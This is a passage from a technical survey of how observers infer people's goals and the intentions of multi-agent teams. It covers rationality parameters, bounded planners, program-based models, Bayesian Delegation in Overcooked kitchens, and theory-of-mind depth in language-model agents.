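Underestimating β is usually safer than overestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies observers that infer a reward function, or how much a person values each outcome, instead of picking a goal from a list. It proves that when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward function stays among the best-fitting ones for any β. A low β then only makes the observer less confident, though that can keep a teammate waiting.

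A designer can also estimate β by asking people to pursue a known reward. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people who steered through a grid with slippery controls, and the fitted β led to better inferences than the usual default of 1. In simulations, fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention only to extreme outcomes, but not when they were too optimistic. Modeling the exact bias often led to much better inferences than fitting β.

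β describes random errors, so it fits poorly when a bias pushes every choice in the same direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who looks at most four steps ahead and takes a nearby reward because they don't see a better one farther off. An observer that assumes a Boltzmann policy concludes that the person values the two rewards nearly equally. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of people's errors impaired inference far more than the errors themselves did.

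Two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about how accurate the model of the person must be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. The paper considers these conditions likely to hold for several simulated biases. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They object that the earlier analysis assumes a single reward function fits the data best, when in most real cases several fit equally well.

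A wrong β on its own is harmless in the special case where the observer knows how often a person chooses each action in every state, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and leaves their order unchanged. A teammate who has seen one step in a corridor doesn't know these frequencies, so a wrong β may change which rewards they infer to be higher.

### When the goal isn't on the list

The posteriors of the listed goals always add up to 1, so one of them can look almost certain even if the partner wants none of them. Suppose the partner wants salt from cell 5, but salt is not on the observer's list. After the partner takes two steps right, an observer with β = 1 gives the plates a posterior of 0.98, but the partner then stops one cell short of them.

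*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who keeps pushing a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's designers gave it a list of things people might care about, but left out height above the table. An ordinary Bayesian observer would treat the pushes as evidence about which item on the list the person cares about, without testing whether the list contains the right one.

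Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's experiments had already suggested that a low β can be a symptom of a missing goal. Bobu and colleagues turn this into a test by having the robot infer β together with the goal:

$$P(g, \beta \mid o) \propto P(o \mid g, \beta)\,P(g, \beta)$$

If every goal fits the behaviour only when β is low, the robot's list of goals is probably incomplete, and the robot should stop trusting its predictions. For example, the partner in the corridor might be on the phone, pacing right, left, right and left again. If the robot considers only β = 3 and β = 0.1, and starts by treating them as equally likely, the lower value is now about 10,000 times as probable as the higher one.

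This check would not detect the partner who wants salt, because two steps right fit the plates well and make β = 3 about twice as probable as β = 0.1. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to get worse as the list of goals grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain a goal that roughly fits.

Even so, a robot that can detect when its model is failing can behave better without finding out what the person wants. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and flew a simulated drone around replays of them. In one test, people walked to two places on the drone's list and then to a third that wasn't on it. A drone that kept re-estimating β finished its flight several seconds sooner than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, and came no closer to the walkers.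 In another test, people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, and re-estimating β made the flight faster and safer.

### Telling goals from errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an observer cannot avoid all these assumptions by learning a person's goals and typical errors together from behaviour alone. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the agent's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

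A partner who always walks left to the tomatoes may want tomatoes and be good at getting them, may want plates but always choose the worst possible route, or may want nothing and walk left anyway. All three explanations predict the same steps, so watching for longer doesn't help distinguish them. The proof assumes the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both, so that the agent wants the opposite and chooses the actions that get it the least of what it wants, makes the program barely longer. An agent that wants nothing and follows fixed behaviour may need a shorter program than a person with realistic biases. This part of the argument is less rigorous, because program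 length depends on the programming language, but it is hard to think of a sensible language that would reverse the result.

The drone doesn't need to settle this question, since it only has to predict where people will walk. A teammate who wants to help does need to settle it, because the three explanations call for different help. In practice, every recogniser settles it by assumption. A Boltzmann policy with a positive β, for example, rules out the perverse partner from the start. People make similar assumptions about each other, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree on who is being irrational. So goal recognition is still possible despite the proof, but the evidence for a model of people's errors has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour the model will interpret. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration is one such source, provided that people adopt the goal they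 are given.

### Agents that plan a little at a time

One response is to keep the planner but give it human limits. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume that people plan a few steps, carry them out, and plan again. Mistakes then come from not looking far enough ahead, as when someone locks themselves out because they didn't think about the keys.

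Their model agent has a goal and a partial plan. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, the agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will consider before it acts. Medium budgets are the most likely and very large ones are rare. It then searches for a route, and picks the next state $s$ to consider with probability

$$P(s) \propto e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$$

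where $f(s,g)$ is the cost of reaching $s$ plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost to the goal $g$, and γ controls how haphazard the search is. When the budget is spent, the agent follows the partial plan that leads to the last state it picked. That state is likely to be a promising one if the estimate is good and γ is low.

The observer uses this model to infer goals from actions, with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). SIPS keeps a set of hypotheses, called particles, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observation, it raises the weight of particles whose plans predicted what happened and lowers the weight of the others. It can also replace particles of very low weight with copies of better ones. The posterior probability of a goal is its particles' share of the total weight. SIPS extends a particle's plan only when the plan runs out, so it never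 has to compute a complete plan for every goal in advance.

The researchers tested this on a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door. In one run, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first. It can now never reach the gem. Under Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula, no plan for the blue gem contains these actions, so the cost of complying is infinite and the likelihood is 0. SIPS infers that the agent wants the blue gem as soon as it opens the door, because a short-sighted agent would open that door only if it wanted what lay behind it. Backtracking is informative for the same reason. If an agent walks towards a gem and then returns for a key, it probably wants something that needs the key.

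Eight people watched ten such runs and judged the agent's goal. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann observer.

The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after half of the agent's actions, and the average computing time per step. The Boltzmann observer had to compute values for a huge number of states, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried a version that was given in advance the states the agent would visit.

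| Task | Goals | SIPS | Boltzmann observer | Boltzmann observer with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 56% (2.6 s) | 42% (0.2 s) | 44% (0.1 s) |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% (0.9 s) | 33% (154 s) | 60% (7.0 s) |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | 84% (4.2 s) | 49% (64 s) | 80% (2.1 s) |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% (28 s) | 5% (1,069 s) | 100% (6.0 s) |

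The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than chance on the gem and server tasks because its calculations hadn't converged, so those results reflect limited computing power rather than how agents behave. The version with advance knowledge, which no real observer would have, is a fairer test of the Boltzmann assumption, and it beat SIPS on the server task. In the small taxi task, where the calculations did converge, the ordinary Boltzmann observer had overtaken SIPS by the time it had seen three quarters of the actions, at 92 per cent to 67.

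Many of the test runs came from the same kind of agent that SIPS assumes. When five people controlled the agent instead, SIPS still ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of the gem problems and 73 per cent of the word problems after three quarters of the actions. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and both tasks are puzzles that mainly require planning ahead.

A year later, some of the same researchers added two more kinds of mistake. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), an agent can confuse its goal with a similar one or carry out an action it didn't plan. An agent that wants to spell "pear" may stack the blocks as "paer". A Boltzmann observer then favours "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer", while people and the new model both favour "pear". The model's inferences correlated with people's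 at 0.87 in the gem task and 0.86 in the word task. But for simple slips, Boltzmann observers matched people's judgements as well as the new model did, or slightly better.

This richer model would not help the teammate in the corridor. If the partner otherwise takes the shortest route and slips once in twenty steps, the posterior for the tomatoes after the mistaken step is 0.05, even lower than with β = 1. A single step doesn't contain enough information to distinguish a slip from a choice, so the observer has to see how far the partner goes. Alanqary and colleagues point out that somebody who turns back one step outside the front door has probably made a slip, while somebody who turns back at the bus stop probably forgot to plan for something.

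Other researchers infer people's limits from their behavior. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, jointly estimate each person's goal and how much computation they do. Their models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant, and predicting human chess moves. The estimated budgets also correlated with the chess players' skill. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate which objects a driver fails to pay attention to. They used real traffic scenes, but the drivers were artificial agents. Each of these models accounts for one known kind of error, and a designer still has to decide which kinds to include.

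### People who follow scripts

A more radical response is that much everyday behaviour involves little planning of any kind. When someone waits at a crossing for the green light and then walks, an observer can predict this without knowing where they are going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, propose representing such routines as short computer programs. Their system, ROTE, shows a language model what an agent has seen and done so far and asks it to write Python programs that would behave the same way. It generates 30 of them and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

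$$P(\lambda \mid h) \propto P(\lambda) \prod_t P(a_t \mid o_t, \lambda)$$

Here λ is a program, $h$ is the history, and $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observed and did at time $t$. The prior $P(\lambda)$ is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. Each program outputs one action at a time, which gets probability 1 − ε. The other actions share the small remainder ε, so one unexpected step doesn't eliminate a program. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs and takes a weighted vote.

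Suppose the partner in the corridor always steps right to greet a colleague before going left for the tomatoes. Two programs might describe this behavior, "go left until the wall" and "step right once, then go left until the wall". With ε = 0.1, the steps right, left, left have a likelihood of 0.081 under the first program and 0.729 under the second. With equal priors, the second is therefore nine times as probable, and ROTE can now predict the step right. A planning model given only the map would treat that step as a mistake every time.

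Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid where agents move around and carry coloured blocks, and in a household simulator where a robot does chores such as tidying toys. They compared it with a neural network trained to imitate recorded behaviour, a language model that predicted actions directly, and AutoToM, which combines a language model with inverse planning. ROTE was the most accurate in every setting, by up to 50 per cent. The table gives the best result for each of the three methods that used language models.

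| Test | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial agents in the grid, next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People in the grid, next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household robot, next tool used | 54% | 33% | 5% |

The researchers wrote the grid's ten artificial agents by hand as finite state machines, which are programs with a fixed set of internal states and rules for switching between them. This gave an obvious advantage to a method that searches for programs. Most of the agents patrolled or cycled in a fixed pattern, and only three searched for routes.

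The behaviour in the human test was also scripted. Ten people acted out the same ten routines, and 25 others tried to predict what they would do. ROTE predicted the next action about as well as the 25 people. It did better than them on repetitive routines, such as walking in an L shape, and worse when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The test shows that ROTE recognises scripts when people are following them, but it doesn't measure how often people do so in ordinary life.

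The household test is the strongest evidence for ROTE, because a language model, rather than a hand-written script, controlled the robot. But when Jha and colleagues required the programs to be strict state machines, accuracy with their main language model fell from 54 to 44 per cent. With a smaller model the strict version did better, though the difference was within the error. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may work better for goal-directed agents like this robot.

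The comparison with AutoToM can't settle that question. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, while random guessing among the grid's six actions would be right about 17 per cent of the time. That looks more like a failure to produce usable answers than evidence against inverse planning. All three language models were also small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and a stronger one might improve any of these methods.

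ROTE has a practical advantage that depends less on the baselines. Writing the programs is slow, but running them is fast, so predicting many steps ahead takes little longer than predicting one. The programs that ROTE wrote after observing an agent for 20 steps in one grid could also predict its behavior in a different grid, less accurately than before but better than the other methods.

### Behaviour without goals

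ROTE is generative because it produces behaviour and compares it with what the agent did. But it doesn't infer the agent's goals, and Jha and colleagues evaluate only its predictions of actions. A model can therefore be generative without being based on goals, so an argument for one property doesn't necessarily support the other.

This could matter to a teammate in the corridor. After the tomatoes and the plates swap places, the program "step right once, then go left until the wall" still predicts that the partner will go left, as the old table does. The program "find the tomatoes and walk to them" would adjust to the swap, but only because the language model that wrote it included a goal. ROTE can write either kind of program, and both fit the original trips equally well.

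Jha and colleagues reply that if a belief is just a disposition to act, then a model that captures an agent's internal states and rules has also captured its beliefs. This is reasonable for an agent that succeeds, but an agent can also get stuck, like the one in front of the blue gem's second door. A program might predict perfectly that the agent will keep standing there, but a teammate couldn't use that prediction to work out what to do. An observer that has inferred the agent's goal can bring a key.

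A model can combine programs with goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that learns tasks from a few demonstrations by inferring Python programs. These programs express what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, including subgoals, their order and constraints on where things go. To score a program, the system estimates how likely a planner of limited ability would be to produce the demonstration while pursuing that program's goals.

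## How are the intentions of several agents inferred at once?

An observer can run a separate recogniser on each agent, but this can miss what the agents are doing together. Suppose one person in the corridor walks left to the tomatoes while another walks right to the plates. They may be preparing a meal together or be strangers on separate errands. In both cases, the separate recognisers infer "tomatoes" for one person and "plates" for the other.

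### What a team intends

Demiris draws on Michael Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity, in which people respond to each other's intentions and actions and are committed both to the joint activity and to helping each other do their parts. Each person has their own plan, but the plans have to fit together. If the person fetching the plates finds the cupboard locked, a teammate will bring the key, but a stranger probably won't. An observer may therefore have to wait until something goes wrong to learn whether two people are a team.

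The philosopher John Searle went further and argued that a collective intention can't be reduced to individual intentions. Whether or not he is right, the observer has to consider hypotheses about the whole group, including the shared goal and each member's role in reaching it.

Roles matter because, as Albrecht and Stone point out, a member's behaviour can be misleading when seen alone. Suppose the gate in front of the tomatoes is closed again, and its button is next to the plates in cell 6. One person walks to cell 6 while another waits at the gate. If we watch only the walker, they seem to want the plates. But since the other person is waiting at the gate, the two probably want the tomatoes, and the walker's role is to press the button.

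The most direct way to model a group is to treat it as a single agent that chooses everyone's actions at once. With five actions each, four people have 625 joint actions and eight have 390,625. Knowledge of how teams work can narrow the search. Albrecht and Stone describe a robot soccer problem from Bowling and McCracken, in which a player joins a team without being told its tactics. The newcomer has a playbook that lists the roles in each play and the actions for each role. It scores each play by how well it matches what the others are doing, then takes a role in the best match.

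An observer can also infer whether agents are cooperating at all. In 2014, Yue, Zha and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition using Logical Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, using a game where two warriors hunt four monsters on a grid. The warriors either hunt separately or meet beside a monster and attack it together. The recogniser is descriptive, with stored probabilities for switching between hunting separately and together, and for how long each lasts. In one run, warrior B reached the meeting place first and waited there. The recogniser identified warrior A's target with certainty while A was still on the way, which would have been harder from watching A alone. But the researchers selected this run, and the recogniser used the same hand-set switching probabilities as the game.

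### Beliefs about beliefs

When an agent tries to predict its partner, the partner may also be trying to predict the agent. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) gives the standard formal account of this problem, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (interactive POMDP). It extends the ordinary POMDP by giving agent $i$ beliefs about both the state $s$ and a model $m_j$ of the other agent, $j$. That model can include $j$'s preferences and beliefs, and those beliefs can be about $i$.

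Their version of the tiger game shows why this matters. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. A listener correctly hears which side the growl comes from 85 per cent of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random.

Suppose an agent hears two growls from the left. If nobody has opened a door, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97, and opening the right-hand door gains about 6.7 points on average. If the other agent opened a door between the growls, only the second growl counts. The probability is then 0.85, and opening the right-hand door loses 6.5 points on average, so the agent should keep listening. The agent may hear a door creak, but creaks are only 90 per cent reliable. It therefore helps to know how likely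 the other agent was to open a door, which depends on what that agent had heard and believed.

An ordinary POMDP treats the other agent as noise, for example as a fixed 20 per cent chance that a door opens on each turn. It can't learn that this particular partner is patient. In an interactive POMDP, agent $i$ updates its beliefs after acting and observing $o_i$ by

$$b'(s', m_j') \propto \sum_{s,\,m_j} b(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m_j)\,P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\,P(o_i \mid s', a_i, a_j)\,P(m_j' \mid m_j, a_i, a_j, s')$$

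Here $b$ is the old belief, $b'$ is the new one, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two agents' actions. The first factor after the second sum is the probability that $j$ takes action $a_j$ under a given model. The next two describe how the world then changes and how well that change fits what $i$ observed. The last describes what $j$ has probably observed and how this has changed $j$'s beliefs.

Beliefs about beliefs could go on forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut them off at a chosen level. A level-0 agent treats others as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent also considers level-1 models, and so on. If an agent considers up to $M$ models at each level, reasoning at level $l$ means solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models at each level, reasoning at level 3 means solving about a thousand POMDPs.

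Each of those problems is hard in itself. It is PSPACE-hard over a limited number of steps, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. It is undecidable over an unlimited number of steps, so no algorithm can solve every case. Even writing the beliefs down is difficult. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) proves that interactive beliefs with two or more levels of nesting can't in general assign a probability to every belief the other agent might have, so designers have to restrict how complicated the beliefs can be.

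A few levels of recursive reasoning may be enough. Albrecht and Stone cite a study in which Camerer and colleagues fitted a model to a large set of games played by people and found an average depth of 1.5 levels. De Weerd and colleagues found that artificial players of rock-paper-scissors and a negotiation game gained little from reasoning more than two levels deep.

Teams can avoid the problem if someone computes a joint plan beforehand and gives each member their part. But teammates who share a goal without having agreed on a plan have to work out who is doing what.

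### Dividing up the cooking

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed Bayesian Delegation, a method for this situation. They tested it in small grid kitchens based on the video game Overcooked, where agents chop tomatoes and lettuce, put them on plates and deliver them. All the agents can see the whole kitchen and know the recipe, but they can't communicate.

Each agent maintains a probability for every allocation of agents to sub-tasks. With two agents and two sub-tasks, such as chopping the tomato and chopping the lettuce, there are four allocations: two in which they split the work and two in which they both work on the same item. The agent updates these probabilities by inverse planning, as an observer of a single agent would, but multiplies the likelihoods across agents as well as over time. For an allocation $\alpha$ that gives agent $i$ the sub-task $\mathcal{T}_i$,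 and a history $H$ of states and actions,

$$P(\alpha \mid H) \propto P(\alpha) \prod_t \prod_i P(a_{i,t} \mid s_t, \mathcal{T}_i)$$

A Boltzmann policy with the sub-task as its goal gives the probability of each action. An agent includes its own actions in the product but ignores its private knowledge of what it meant to do. Judging itself as a third party would helps it reach the same conclusion as its teammates.

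The prior also depends on the planner. It is 0 for any allocation with a sub-task that can't start yet. For the others,

$$P(\alpha) \propto \sum_{\mathcal{T} \in \alpha} \frac{1}{V_{\mathcal{T}}(s)}$$

where $V_{\mathcal{T}}(s)$ is the estimated cost of finishing the sub-task from the current state. Allocations that get the work done quickly therefore start with a higher probability. The agents compute a new prior whenever somebody finishes a sub-task or a new one becomes possible.

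Suppose Ann is in cell 1 of the corridor and Ben is in cell 5, with the tomatoes in cell 0 and the plates in cell 6. We consider only the two allocations in which they fetch different things. If each fetches the nearer item, both have one step to go, so the weight is 1 + 1 = 2. If each fetches the farther item, both have five steps to go, so the weight is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. Normalizing these weights gives priors of 0.83 and 0.17. If Ann now steps right and Ben steps left, then with β = 1 the probability that each is fetching the farther item rises to 0.92, while an agent that never updated its beliefs would still put it at 0.17.

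An agent then acts on the most probable allocation. If its teammate has a different sub-task, it predicts the teammate's movements as if everyone else were standing still, and plans its own route around them. This is the level-1 reasoning described above. If they share a sub-task, it works out the best joint plan, as if a central planner controlled them both, and carries out its own part. Joint planning lets the agents discover that they can pass things across a counter that neither can cross.

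Wang and colleagues compared their method with four others, in three kitchens with three recipes each. "Fixed beliefs" uses the same prior as their method but never updates it. "Uniform priors" updates but starts with every allocation equally probable. "Divide and conquer" never lets two agents share a sub-task, and "greedy" agents do whatever they can finish soonest without considering anyone else. In the table, all agents in a team use the same method. A run ended after 100 time steps if the meal wasn't ready. A "shuffle" is an action that undoes the one before.

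| Method | Time steps, two agents | Shuffles, two agents | Time steps, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 1.0 | 34.5 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 2.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 5.3 | 56.8 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 17.2 | 75.9 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 13.1 | 67.2 |

Much of the gain comes from the prior. With two agents, replacing it with a uniform one adds about 15 time steps, while switching off updating adds only 2.3, which could be due to chance. Agents with the same prior can compute the same favourite allocation before anyone moves, so the prior works rather like a silent agreement. The planner is very useful here, mainly for working out a sensible division of labour and less for interpreting the partner's actions.

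Updating beliefs matters more with three agents, where it saves almost seven steps. It also matters when several ways to proceed are equally good. In one kitchen, a counter separates two agents so that neither can make a salad alone, and they can combine the lettuce, tomato and plate in three orders. Agents with fixed beliefs can agree on an order only by luck. They also get stuck when one holds a plate, the other holds the lettuce, and neither puts anything down.

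Agents that rely on a shared prior to coordinate might fail with a stranger, so the researchers also paired each method with all the others. Bayesian Delegation needed 48.3 steps on average, uniform priors 48.8 and fixed beliefs 50.0. A uniform prior slows the agents down when both start with it, but makes little difference when one partner has a better prior. Updating beliefs helped most clearly with a greedy partner, where Bayesian Delegation took 58.9 steps and fixed beliefs took 63.3. Two greedy agents took 71.1. These differences are modest, and all the partners were programs that used the same kind of planner.

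In a third test, 45 people watched six scenes of two agents cooking and judged what each was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the other four methods did. The paper emphasises that the model never trained on human data, but its β of 1.3 was fitted to this experiment. The participants only watched, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with a human partner.

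The method has trouble recognising when an agent's part in a shared sub-task is over. An agent that has passed the lettuce across the counter should move on, but it keeps planning as part of the pair. The number of possible allocations also grows quickly with the number of agents. With four sub-tasks, there are 16 allocations for two agents and over a million for ten. Wang and colleagues expect larger groups to need simpler devices, such as hierarchies, norms and conventions.

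### Partners who reason to the same depth

Bayesian Delegation sets a fixed depth for an agent's reasoning about its teammates. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when language-model agents reason to different depths. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others. An agent with order-0 theory of mind treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, and an order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1.

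In Mu and colleagues' simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose A or B, and each earns 5 points if their choices differ. Suppose both have just chosen A. An order-0 agent sees that its partner chose A and switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two order-1 agents therefore both stay with A forever, while an order-0 and an order-2 agent switch back and forth together. Mu and colleagues call two agents "aligned" if their orders differ by exactly one, and only aligned agents coordinate.

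The tests used agents based on Llama 3.3 70B. Besides the choice game, the tasks included moving past each other in a small grid and cooking soup in Overcooked. Failed runs count as 30 steps in the grid and 100 in Overcooked.

| Orders of the two agents | Choice game, points out of 75 | Grid, steps | Overcooked, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 96.4 |
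| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 48.9 |

The effect is large, but these tasks are unusually sensitive to it. The choice game always started with both agents making the same choice, and the kitchen was completely symmetric. One agent has to give way, and nothing in the situation indicates which. In an ordinary kitchen, one cook is usually closer to the stove, and a prior like the one in Bayesian Delegation could settle which one gives way.

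The pattern weakened when Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and made the language model's answers more random. Orders 0 and 2 now scored 64 out of 75 points, while orders 1 and 2 scored 47. Mu and colleagues made both changes at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

An agent can also infer its partner's order. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that simulates three partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and checks which one predicts the real partner's actions. One version always uses the simulated partner with the fewest mistakes so far. The other, called Hedge, gives each simulated partner a weight, divides that weight by about 2.7 after every wrong prediction, and picks a partner with probability proportional to its weight. This is much like a Bayesian update on how the partner thinks instead of what it wants.

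Both versions scored at least 70 points in the choice game with fixed partners, nearly as many as an agent of the right order would score. But two copies of the first version scored 0 when they played each other, presumably because they kept adapting at the same time. Two copies of Hedge scored 68, because Hedge's random choices let one of them break the pattern.

A later comparison found a smaller benefit. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) used the adaptive agent as a baseline in three Overcooked kitchens, with a smaller language model, Qwen3-8B. The adaptive agent scored 98.9 on average, against 94.7 for the same model with no special method and 98.7 for an agent that reasoned three times and took the majority decision. The paper's own method, which trains an agent to predict its partner's thoughts as a series of vectors instead of words, scored 106.7. An agent told its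 partner's next action and intention scored 117.7, so better recognition could raise scores considerably, and adjusting the depth of reasoning captured only a small part of that gain.

### Watching several teams from outside

An outside observer may not know which agents are on the same team. Two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings may be surveying the area together, attacking together, or on unrelated errands. In 2010, Bikramjit Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle proved that recognising the plans of several agents is NP-complete when the number of agents can vary, even in a restricted version of the problem. No known method solves every such problem exactly in polynomial time.

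*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents MAGR-BB, a method that infers the teams and their goals together. It estimates how probable each agent's actions would be if the agent belonged to a certain team with a certain goal. Zhang and colleagues' landmark model also sorts agents into groups, but by how similar their behaviour looks.

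In the test, four agents form two teams of two, and each team builds a tower from its own seven blocks. The tower has two, three or four blocks in a particular order, which gives 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 possible goals per team. There are three ways to pair up the agents and two ways to assign the pairs to the two sets of blocks. The observer therefore has 6 × 1,092 × 1,092 = 7,154,784 complete hypotheses to consider after every step.

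To score possible teams and goals, Thomas and colleagues train one neural network by reinforcement learning. Its input describes the blocks, the agent, the agent's supposed teammates and their supposed goal. The input also includes the latest actions of teammates who come earlier in a fixed order, so the network can represent coordination within a team. The network outputs a probability for each possible action. During recognition, the observer leaves the recorded states and actions unchanged and varies only the supposed team and goal.

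The score of team $T$ with goal $g$ after $t$ steps is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$S_t(T, g) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sum_{i \in T} \log \max\big(\pi(a_\tau^i \mid s_\tau, T, g, c_\tau^i),\ \varepsilon\big)$$

Here π is the network's probability for the action, $c_\tau^i$ stands for the earlier teammates' actions, and ε is a tiny number that stops one impossible-looking action from making the score minus infinity. At the end, a team whose supposed goal hasn't been achieved also loses 2 points. The score of a complete hypothesis is the sum of its teams' scores:

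$$S_t(T_1, g_1, \ldots, T_K, g_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} S_t(T_k, g_k)$$

This sum lets the observer rule out hypotheses without building them. Suppose that under one pairing, the first team's best goal scores −3 and the second team's best goal scores −4. No combination of goals under that pairing can score above −7. If the observer wants only the top ten hypotheses and already has ten that score above −7, it can discard all 1,192,464 combinations at once. Scores never rise as the observer sees more steps, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. An upper limit calculated at an earlier step therefore remains valid, and if it is already too low for the top ten, the observer doesn't need to run the network for that pairing again.

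For each pairing that survives, the observer sorts each team's goals from best to worst, then works down the lists from the top until no remaining combination can reach the top ten. At the final step it builds 10 complete hypotheses instead of 7,154,784, and it finds the same top ten as an exhaustive search.

The whole process runs 2.91 times as fast as the exhaustive search, or 2.43 times as fast when random actions disrupt a fifth of the steps. This speedup is much smaller than the drop in hypotheses, because building a hypothesis only means adding two numbers. The observer still has to score teams and goals with the network, and pruning reduces this work by only about half, or by 39 per cent at the highest level of noise.

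MAGR-BB identified both teams and both goals correctly in every trial, but there were only five trials at each of four noise levels. A recogniser that was right 60 per cent of the time would get five out of five about once in 13 attempts. Without noise, the observer had the right teams after 1.6 steps on average, but the right goals only after 6.4 steps out of 7. By then the towers were nearly finished, and anyone who waited for the last step could have read the goals off the blocks, but a teammate would need to know them much earlier.

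Finding the teams was also easier than usual, because teammates shared a set of blocks that the other team didn't use. Teams working in one kitchen would take longer to identify. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and list shared resources, larger teams and incomplete observation among the things still to test. At present the observer must see every state and action, and it needs a list of the possible ways to divide the agents into teams. If teams can be any size, there are 15 ways to divide four agents and 115,975 ways to divide ten.

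The pruning also depends on each team's score being independent of what the other teams want. Teams can still share a workspace under this assumption, but it excludes some behaviour that matters when they do. If two cooks leave the stove free because another pair will need it, their detour looks inefficient to an observer that scores them without considering the other pair's goal. Scoring the two pairs together would explain the detour, but the total would no longer be a simple sum of team scores, so the observer could no longer discard a million combinations at once.

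## Can a language model take the planner's place?

Almost every planner described so far needed a designer to supply a list of possible goals and a formal description of the task. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) presents this as a shared limitation of Bayesian recognisers, because it makes them hard to use with open-ended instructions in ordinary language. Large language models have learned a good deal about what people want and how everyday tasks work, so researchers have begun to use them to address this limitation.

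A language model can suggest goals for a planner to test or translate a description of the task into a form that a planner can use. It can also replace the planner by estimating the likelihoods itself or naming the most likely goal directly.

### Suggesting goals

Listing everything in the kitchen would let an observer recognise a partner who wants salt, but the planner would have to run for every item. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) let the list of possible goals change while the agent acts. They returned to the task of guessing which word an agent is spelling with blocks, but allowed the goal to be any English word of three to eight letters. The 9 to 11 blocks on the table could spell between about 150 and 800 such words.

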